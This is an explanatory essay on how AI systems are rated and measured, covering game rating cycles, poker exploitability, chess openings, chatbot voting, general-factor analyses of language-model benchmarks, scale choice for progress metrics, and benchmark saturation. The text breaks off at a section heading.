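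One of their test games, Colonel Blotto, shows why. Two players each divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 1-4-5 beats 5-1-4, which beats 4-5-1, which beats 1-4-5. A program that trains by learning to beat its latest version can cycle through these three splits forever, beating its previous version each time without improving.

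Balduzzi and colleagues compare the strength of two populations of players by having each field its best mix against the other. Adding a member can never make a population weaker. They also built a training method in which the useful members practise against opponents they already beat or tie with, which exaggerates their different strengths. This method produced stronger populations than training against the latest version did. But a population can still be missing a player that matters, just as someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

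### Where the cycles are

Ratings would be useless if most games were like Colonel Blotto, but *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with strategies arranged from weakest to strongest. A few strategies at the bottom lose to almost everything, and a few at the top beat almost everything. The wide middle contains a huge number of strategies of similar strength that counter one another.

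"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, each strategy encodes its own serial number in its early moves. Both players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows that the rules of Go allow such a cycle, not that a tester is likely to meet one.

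The evidence about more ordinary play comes from nine real games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a tiny board. For most of them, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs that search ahead to different depths, including some that try to lose. They found the equilibrium mix of these programs, set its members aside as one group, and repeated this with the programs that remained. A large group means many programs of similar strength are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top and bottom, except in Blotto, where they kept growing towards the top.

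This suggests that a rating list is more trustworthy for the best players than for average ones. However, most programs in the sample search in similar ways, so the sample may have missed unusual strategies that beat strong programs. Strong Go programs, for example, have lost to otherwise weak opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat them.

### Distance from perfect play

Some games allow a measure that doesn't depend on other players. Computers have solved Connect Four and checkers, which means that they can play them without ever doing worse than the starting position allows. In chess, they have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces. A tester can give a player solved positions and count how often it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. But this count doesn't measure how well a player gets fallible opponents to make mistakes. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe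 always draw with each other, yet one may set more traps and beat children more often.

Poker needs a different standard, because the players can't see each other's cards and have to be unpredictable. That standard is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random with equal chances has an exploitability of zero. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is one game in four.

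In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, announced a nearly unexploitable strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10^14 points at which a player has to decide something. Their program played against itself and, after each round, shifted towards actions that it would have done better to choose. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of computers, its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.)

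Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to detect the program's remaining flaw reliably. If a perfectly chosen opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands), the program would still have roughly a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead by luck.

No-limit poker, in which players choose how much to bet, can have more than 10^160 decision points. Lisý and Bowling couldn't compute the best possible opponent for such a game, so they built a cruder one in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). This opponent can check what the program being tested would do with each of the 1,326 possible private hands, and uses this to work out which hands the program probably holds. It then chooses its next action as if there would be no more betting afterwards. The best possible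 opponent would win at least as much, so the cruder opponent's winnings are a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition had beaten one another by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, along with two older programs, and found that all four could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but it had lost to Slumbot, one of the others, in the competition. Close results between strong programs are therefore weak evidence of how far any of them is from perfect play.

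Always folding is less exploitable than Slumbot's strategy, but it loses 750 milli-big-blinds per hand to everyone, including opponents that Slumbot would beat. Exploitability measures how safe a player is against an opponent who knows the player's whole strategy. It is the right measure for someone who expects such an opponent, but it can be a poor guide to how much a player will win against ordinary ones.

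A program that beats a crude opponent may still be easy to exploit. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that distinguished between all hands but considered only a few bet sizes. Their test opponent lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when limited to those same bet sizes, but won 2,403 thousandths per hand when it could use more.

More recent claims about no-limit poker are based on match results. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that the program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about four times what strong professionals typically win. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), language models given written poker advice lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. This is impressive for models without special poker training, but doing better against one opponent does not show that they are less exploitable than Slumbot.

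### Why chess engines start from unbalanced positions

Chess engines are now so good that they usually draw with each other. The tester Stefan Pohl had two of the strongest, Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, play 1,000 games from balanced openings. Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916.

The size of Stockfish's lead depends on how we count draws. The usual method counts a draw as half a win, which gives Stockfish a score of 52.2% and a lead of 15 Elo points. If we ignore draws, Stockfish won 76% of the remaining games, a lead of about 200 points. Both figures are valid, but they give very different impressions of the gap.

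Organisers get more decisive games by starting engines from openings that favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides after the first game. If each engine wins with the favoured side, or both games are drawn, the engines are tied. An engine gains a lead by winning with the favoured side and drawing with the other.

If an opening has too little bias, both games are drawn, and if it has too much, each engine wins from the better side. In the GitHub discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user described a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could search twice as many positions. The copy that could search more still lost 122 games, so in about a quarter of the 500 openings the worse side probably could not avoid losing.

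The choice of openings can also affect who seems to be ahead. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler describes a match between Stockfish and Leela in which the openings became steadily more unbalanced. After 70 games, each had five wins. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three. Twelve decisive games are a small sample, but Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous season's final.

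Ratings therefore depend on the starting positions as well as on the opponents. In the forum thread *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021), chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman warned that a new top engine would get a much higher rating if more of its games used unbalanced openings. The *y-axis* essay asks whether such matches measure a further part of being good at chess or are no longer really chess, since neither engine would have allowed the bad position to arise. They do measure how well an engine attacks and defends. But if the question is what would happen from the normal starting position, the answer is already known to be a draw nearly every time.

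### Chatbots rated by votes

The same mathematics can rate systems that never play each other. On rating sites such as ArenaAI, a user types a prompt, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model counts each vote as a win and turns the wins into ratings. Unlike a chess player, a chatbot doesn't respond to its rival's moves, so its answer would usually be the same whichever rival appeared beside it. The voters and their prompts are the environment, and changing them can change the winner.

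Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y on 70% of programming prompts and 40% of casual ones. If half the prompts are about programming, X wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 Elo points. If only a fifth are about programming, X wins 46% and trails by 28 points, even though the models and the voters' preferences are the same.

Voters can even create a cycle when each of them is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equally large groups of voters who rank chatbots A, B and C as follows:

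| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of voters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, two-thirds prefer B to chatbot C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. All three get the same rating, although nobody thinks they are equally good. If B's developer enters a second, nearly identical version, A's rating rises and C's falls, as happened in the contest with copies.

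One response, proposed in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), is to estimate a separate table of preferences between agents for each context and find an equilibrium for each table. In the example with X and Y, programming prompts would favour X and casual prompts would favour Y, whatever the mix of prompts on the site. This is more useful to someone who knows what they want a chatbot for, but it requires more data. A site with votes on a hundred kinds of prompt has, on average, only a hundredth of its votes for each kind, so the estimates become much less certain unless they also use information from similar prompts.

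## Can one number stand for a system's capability?

Most people would rather have one number for a chatbot than a separate rating for every kind of prompt. One number is enough to rank systems if those that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else. To show how much better a system is, the number also has to be on an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. The evidence is much stronger for using one number to rank systems than for using it to measure the differences between them.

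### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that accounts for this tendency. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores across a set of tests. Sets of tests that researchers built independently give nearly the same g, and g predicts education, job performance and health.

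The percentage of variance that the first dimension accounts for depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first dimension accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variance. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. Ten unrelated tests would still give 10%, and five would give 20%, so a high percentage is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

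A general factor does not prove that there is a general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will also correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small, separate processes. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent processes and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250, so their scores correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. Ten such tests would have a general factor as strong as the one found in human test scores, although that mind has no general ability. Krakauer therefore separates g as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a cause, which many psychologists dispute.

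### The same pattern among AI systems

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews early searches for a general factor in language models. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Their sample was small and their statistical model fitted poorly by the usual standards. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models and found one factor that affected every benchmark. They had expected separate factors like those in theories of human ability, but couldn't get a statistical model with such factors to fit. That year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found a first dimension even stronger than that factor, using 77 language models and seven benchmarks.

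Later studies mostly found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor across ten popular benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70% of the variance, plus up to two weaker ones. Krakauer's figure is the highest, but it comes from only five benchmarks. The lowest figure comes from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models written versions of 13 psychology experiments, such as repeating digits backwards.

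| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

Abilities correlate in language models, and on ordinary benchmarks they correlate more strongly than in people. But they don't necessarily fall into the same groups as human abilities. Hou and colleagues sorted 13 tasks into five categories of human ability, such as working memory and social reasoning, and used a model's scores on some tasks to predict its score on another in the same category. The categories helped so little that about one in seven random groupings predicted scores at least as well.

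### Why models are an unusual population

Newer language models are better at almost everything, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of years will show higher correlations. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, so this improvement explains only part of the pattern.

Model size explains another part. In Hou and colleagues' data, the first dimension correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), and removing the effect of size reduced the dimension's share from 39% to 27%. Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies often reflects little more than size. He also doubts that there is a stable population of models to sample from, because companies may release only the models that test well and the field changes within months.

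*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a few originals. Treating these copies as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Hardy and colleagues preferred a statistical model with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor, but the part of instruction-following that it didn't explain depended on how developers had trained the model. Training models to follow instructions raised that part and seemed to lower the corresponding part of a test of informal reasoning, though the second effect was less reliable. Developers can therefore push particular abilities in opposite directions even when a general factor is strong.

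Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Among models from September 2024 onwards, the first dimension accounted for only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but this group contained just four models. Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that the leftover scores correlated at −0.24 on average, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. But when five tests count about equally, removing the general factor makes each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation near −1/4 even if no model specialises. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more interesting.

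### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain, using the data behind Epoch's index. The first dimension, general capability, accounted for about half the variance. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models high on it were good at operating computers and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

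Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a strong first dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Similarly, a city with a growing budget may build more libraries and more swimming pools every year, although the two are unrelated. The dimension that singles out Claude is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also help with other tasks.

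The difference matters for tasks that no one has tested. In a deep world, a high general score is a good reason to expect success on an unfamiliar task. In a contingent world, it is mostly evidence that the developer had ample money and attention, and the developer may not have spent any on that task. A benchmark of something unusual could help show which world we are in, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

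### What this means for the relativist

Among current language models on standard benchmarks, the choice of tasks decides the winner less often than one might expect, which weakens the relativist objection to a single number. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, and 0.79 within a category. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.68, and two testers each averaged ten benchmarks with none in common, their averages would correlate at (10 × 0.68)/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 0.96. Chilson and Schwitzgebel oppose a single scale, but they allowed for a clear order where abilities correlate strongly, as they do on these benchmarks.

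But a general factor describes differences within a group of test-takers, not how much any of them can do. If a set of pocket calculators differed only in how often their circuits failed, their scores on addition, multiplication and square roots would correlate almost perfectly, and one factor would account for nearly all the variation in their scores. That would not show that the calculators had general intelligence. An ability that every test-taker has, or that none has, also adds nothing to the factor, because the test-takers don't differ in it.

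The factor can also disappear when the group of test-takers changes. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models show the reverse. No single index can put people above the models on the puzzles and below them on the science. In 2026, using both people and models as test-takers, researchers outside Epoch therefore extended its index to four abilities, which they labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

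Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did, but there were too few scores to identify the four without extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, or about six per test-taker. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs disagreed with the rest about where people stood, mainly on agentic capabilities. One dimension is too few for comparing people with machines, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say exactly which other dimensions to add.

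### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would evaluate systems only on generality and stop looking for an intelligence that explains their scores. They define generality, the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks, as a system's average performance over a chosen distribution of tasks. Testers often combine it with two assumptions that they think evaluation doesn't need: stability, the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and realism, the belief that a real property called intelligence produces the results.

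Their case against realism resembles Thomson's. Overlap between tasks can explain why scores correlate, so a tester gains nothing by adding intelligence to the explanation. They also point out that users don't always prefer the models that do better on the ARC puzzles. Their case against stability is that a fixed set of tasks loses its value as models master it and people's needs change.

Averaging a system's performance over a distribution of tasks avoids a dispute about what intelligence is, but it doesn't solve the relativist's problem, because someone still has to choose the distribution. Dhar and colleagues prove that testing on more tasks gives a more accurate average. If the tasks are independent random draws, using 100 instead of one reduces the error to about a tenth. But benchmarks are not random draws from any distribution, so adding more of them may only make the average more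 precise for the kinds of task that testers like to write.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide whether a system fails on trivial tasks or only on the hardest ones, so they also measure how widely its successes spread across levels of difficulty. They treat a system as more general if this spread is narrow, with success on easy tasks and then a clean decline. But if one system can do everything up to difficulty 1 and another everything up to difficulty 10, their formula makes the weaker system about 32 times as general. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of similar ability, and it can't replace a measure of ability.

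### Why the gaps have no fixed size

Even if one dimension is enough to rank systems, the distances along it may not mean much, as Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Claims about the pace of AI progress need an interval scale. Epoch's index looks like one, but the size of its steps comes from the curve that converts scores into capability.

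Suppose three successive models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The logistic curve puts them at −1, 0 and 2, which makes the second improvement twice as large as the first. Other curves that rise from 0% to 100% can give a different ratio. The complementary log-log curve, P = 1 − e^(−e^x), approaches 100% more abruptly than it leaves 0%, and its mirror image does the opposite.

| Curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Ratio |
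|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1 to 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Its mirror image | 0.64 | 1.69 | 1 to 2.7 |
| Straight line | 23 points | 38 points | 1 to 1.7 |

The three scores are the same in every row, and so is the order of the models. Only the sizes of the improvements change.

Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess statisticians replaced the bell curve with the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the bell curve predicted. It is harder to tell which curve is right for AI benchmarks, because very high and very low scores are noisy. Lewis cites a comparison in which the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in benchmark scores and a straight line cut off at the top and bottom accounted for 86.8%.

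Adding more benchmarks helps us measure the distances between models only if we assume that all the benchmarks' curves have the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the models' order. For example, if we relabel three models' capabilities from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9 and redraw each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score stays the same, but the gaps between the models change from 1 and 1 to 3 and 5. Epoch's method rules this out by allowing the curves to differ only in position and steepness, but Lewis doubts that every benchmark fits that restriction.

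Lewis concedes that changing the curve would affect the details of Epoch's graph more than its general appearance. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on it, so a graph of ranks would look much the same. This similarity isn't very reassuring, because ranks are a bad measure of progress. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a large improvement in a single model, but by a hundred if it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps.

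### Benchmarks that follow the models

Test designers choose questions that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. Epoch's index shows progress speeding up in 2024, around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Testers were then adding many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the new tests, though Lewis acknowledges that a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

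METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because both measures could share the same distortion. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. The longer tasks may separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row, and the best models moved from the short set to the longer one at about the time the trend changed.

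### Time horizons and the size of a leap

Lewis argues that the hours in a time horizon measure the tasks rather than the system's capability, although they seem to avoid the problem of arbitrary units because an hour has a fixed length and zero is a true zero. In the figures he uses, the horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between these releases would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

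The comparison changes considerably on a logarithmic scale. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is about 1.3 doublings, while the increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293 is about 6.4. So the latest step is only about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. This sounds more reasonable, but we chose the logarithmic scale based on our sense of what is reasonable, not on the measurements.

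Lewis suggests that the growth may be exponential because the time a person needs for a task seems to multiply as the task gets harder for that person. A mathematics student might answer in an hour a question that would take most people weeks of study, but few would call the student hundreds of times as capable. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. One could reply that employers pay for time, so a task that takes ten times as long does represent ten times as much of something. Lewis accepts that the data are consistent with either reading.

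### Order and prediction without fixed units

For many purposes, a score only needs to put systems in the right order, and Lewis agrees that benchmarks roughly do this. The order is less reliable at the very top. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their general factor, the new order correlated at 0.86 with the old one, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. A leaderboard is therefore more useful to a company that wants to avoid bad models than to one choosing between the top two.

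Epoch AI converts each value of its index into an expected score on each benchmark, and relabelling the scale also leaves those expected scores unchanged. The index's usefulness depends on how well it predicts, so it can be useful even if its intervals are uneven.

Forecasts of future models depend on the scale on which progress is assumed to be steady. Suppose the longest horizon was one hour two years ago, two hours last year and four hours now. Someone who expects another doubling will predict eight hours next year, while someone who expects another gain of two hours will predict six. Measuring next year's models can show which forecast was better, and forecasts that assume steady doubling have worked well for time horizons so far. The logarithmic scale is therefore good for forecasting horizons, but this doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of capability.

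People can also compare some gaps that they have no unit to measure. Lewis observes that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, we can be confident that GPT-2 and GPT-5 differ more in capability than two minor updates do. For finer questions, Lewis recommends measuring something more specific than general capability. To judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, for instance, we can look at the number of incidents and the price of insurance against them.

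## What saturated benchmarks show

AI developers reach top scores on most benchmarks within a few years, and testers then write harder ones. A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best systems. The systems may have become more capable than the test can measure, or the test may never have measured intelligence.

### Why a test separates systems only near its own difficulty

In item response theory, a small gain in ability raises a system's score most when its chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the score rises by p(1 − p) times the gain, where p is the chance of success. A gain of 0.1 therefore adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% but only 0.1 points at 99%. Luck also has less effect near the top, typically moving a score on a hundred questions by about 5 points at 50% and 1 point at 99%. But the effect of ability shrinks 25-fold between those levels and the effect of luck only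 5-fold, so the same gain is harder to distinguish from luck at 99%.

Psychometricians combine the two effects in a quantity called information, which is the square of the gain in score per unit of ability, divided by the variance due to luck. For one question, the gain and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p).

| Chance of success | Information per question | Score added by 0.1 more ability | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
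|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.1 points | 2,525 |

The table also holds for chances of 10% and 1%, so a test that is far too hard reveals as little as one that is far too easy. Designers can keep a test useful for longer by mixing questions of very different difficulty, but then fewer of the questions are at the right difficulty for any one system.

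### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks and records 14 properties of each. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but low, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

The saturation index takes the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divides it by its standard error, the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce. If the result is R, the index is e^(−R²). It equals 1 when the top five models tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

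"Nearly half" is a rough figure, though. The index doesn't account for how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The categories also depend on the settings. When the researchers compared the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but that difference alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests.

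Most design choices that people expect to reduce saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks that required written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four had hidden questions, too few to show that hiding them doesn't help.

Expert curation seemed to help, since expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Epoch AI staff cite GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that lasted about two years. Its designers paid experts to try one another's questions, which confirmed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists. But expert-made benchmarks also tend to be newer, so the effects of curation and age are hard to separate. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the unsaturated expert-made benchmarks, but The Decoder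 described its first two versions as effectively saturated when the third came out in March 2026.

### FrontierMath: from 13% to 98% in eleven months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Its problems are research-level, and some would take a specialist days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best models could solve very few of them. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro had 31% by January 2026, according to longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

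That last score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. A model with that score could have a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to 99.9%. With a slope of 1, its ability could be anywhere from 2 to more than 7 units above the test's difficulty. Tier 4 measured the weaker model, GPT-5.4 Pro, much more precisely, since a score of 38% put that model's ability within a range of little more than one unit.

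The scores before and after June 2026 also come from different versions of the test. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which repaired 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7. If all of those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached three-fifths of that maximum. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar.

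Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should have done better on the 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers it did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI could see, 52% against 42%, but Epoch doesn't consider either difference statistically significant. These results are fairly good evidence against leakage in March, but they can't rule out leakage for GPT-6 Astra.

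### Three generations of ARC

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. In the 2024 contest on the original version, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. Contestants have to run their programs offline on limited hardware, so these scores lag behind what the largest commercial models can do.

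*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced puzzles with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The score measures efficiency relative to people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's number of actions, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best players, however well someone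 played afterwards.

The scores rose very quickly.

| Date | System | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

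The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated with the memory features but still separates the best models in the standard set-up.

Much of the early gap between AI and people also came from these conditions. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% score scandalous. But OpenAI found that turning on two settings it already used in its own products raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. Also in July, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on them with existing Claude models, using software that made the models write each game's rules as a program and test it.

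The number of actions systems take can still distinguish them after their percentage scores reach the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the memory features on, one version of the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. Another system could need a third as many and still not score above 100%.

### Telling the causes of a high score apart

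A system may score near the maximum on a benchmark because its ability is well above what the questions demand, or because its developers trained it on the same or very similar questions. Testers can distinguish these explanations by testing the system on new questions with the same demands. A system with enough ability should do equally well on these, while one that learned the old questions should do worse.

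noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such a comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Familiarity with old security flaws probably explains part of the drop. The new questions may also have been harder, however, and the comparison separates the two explanations only if somebody has checked that the demands match.

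ARC-AGI-2 is a clearer example of how little a middling score can prove. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 36% on its public leaderboard. That score would have beaten the contest's winner a year earlier. The best models have thousands of times as many parameters and can write essays and software, which nobody would expect this one to do. The result fits Chollet's argument that developers can make a system skilled at a task without making it generally intelligent, and it suggests the argument applies even to the benchmark he created.

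Wrong answer keys, by contrast, make scores level off below 100%. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a perfect system scores about 90%, and its remaining "mistakes" are correct answers. A score of 97% on such a test would be suspicious, since the system would have to reproduce most of the errors in the key. Faulty marking and training on the test can also occur together. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, some tests rejected working solutions and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

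### Scales without a top

Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe scales have no maximum score, but such a scale still needs questions at every level. Similarly, the Kelvin scale has no upper limit, but a mercury thermometer doesn't work above 357 °C, where mercury boils.

ADeLe's battery has no questions above level 5, and recent models have passed that level on many of its scales. Testers have to estimate these models' abilities by extending the curve beyond the data. With a slope of 1, a system at level 7 would answer 88% of level-5 questions correctly, and a system at level 8 would answer 95%. Minor flaws in the test can hide a difference that small. If 5% of the answer keys at level 5 were wrong, even a perfect system would score 95% on those questions, so they alone could not be used to measure an ability above about 7.9.

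METR's time horizon has no upper limit either, but by August 2026 Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) was describing it as saturated, and METR had to add longer tasks. Written rubrics and human working times make a test easier to extend, because new questions go on the same scale as the old ones, but somebody still has to write questions that the best systems fail, and know the right answers.

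### Problems nobody has solved

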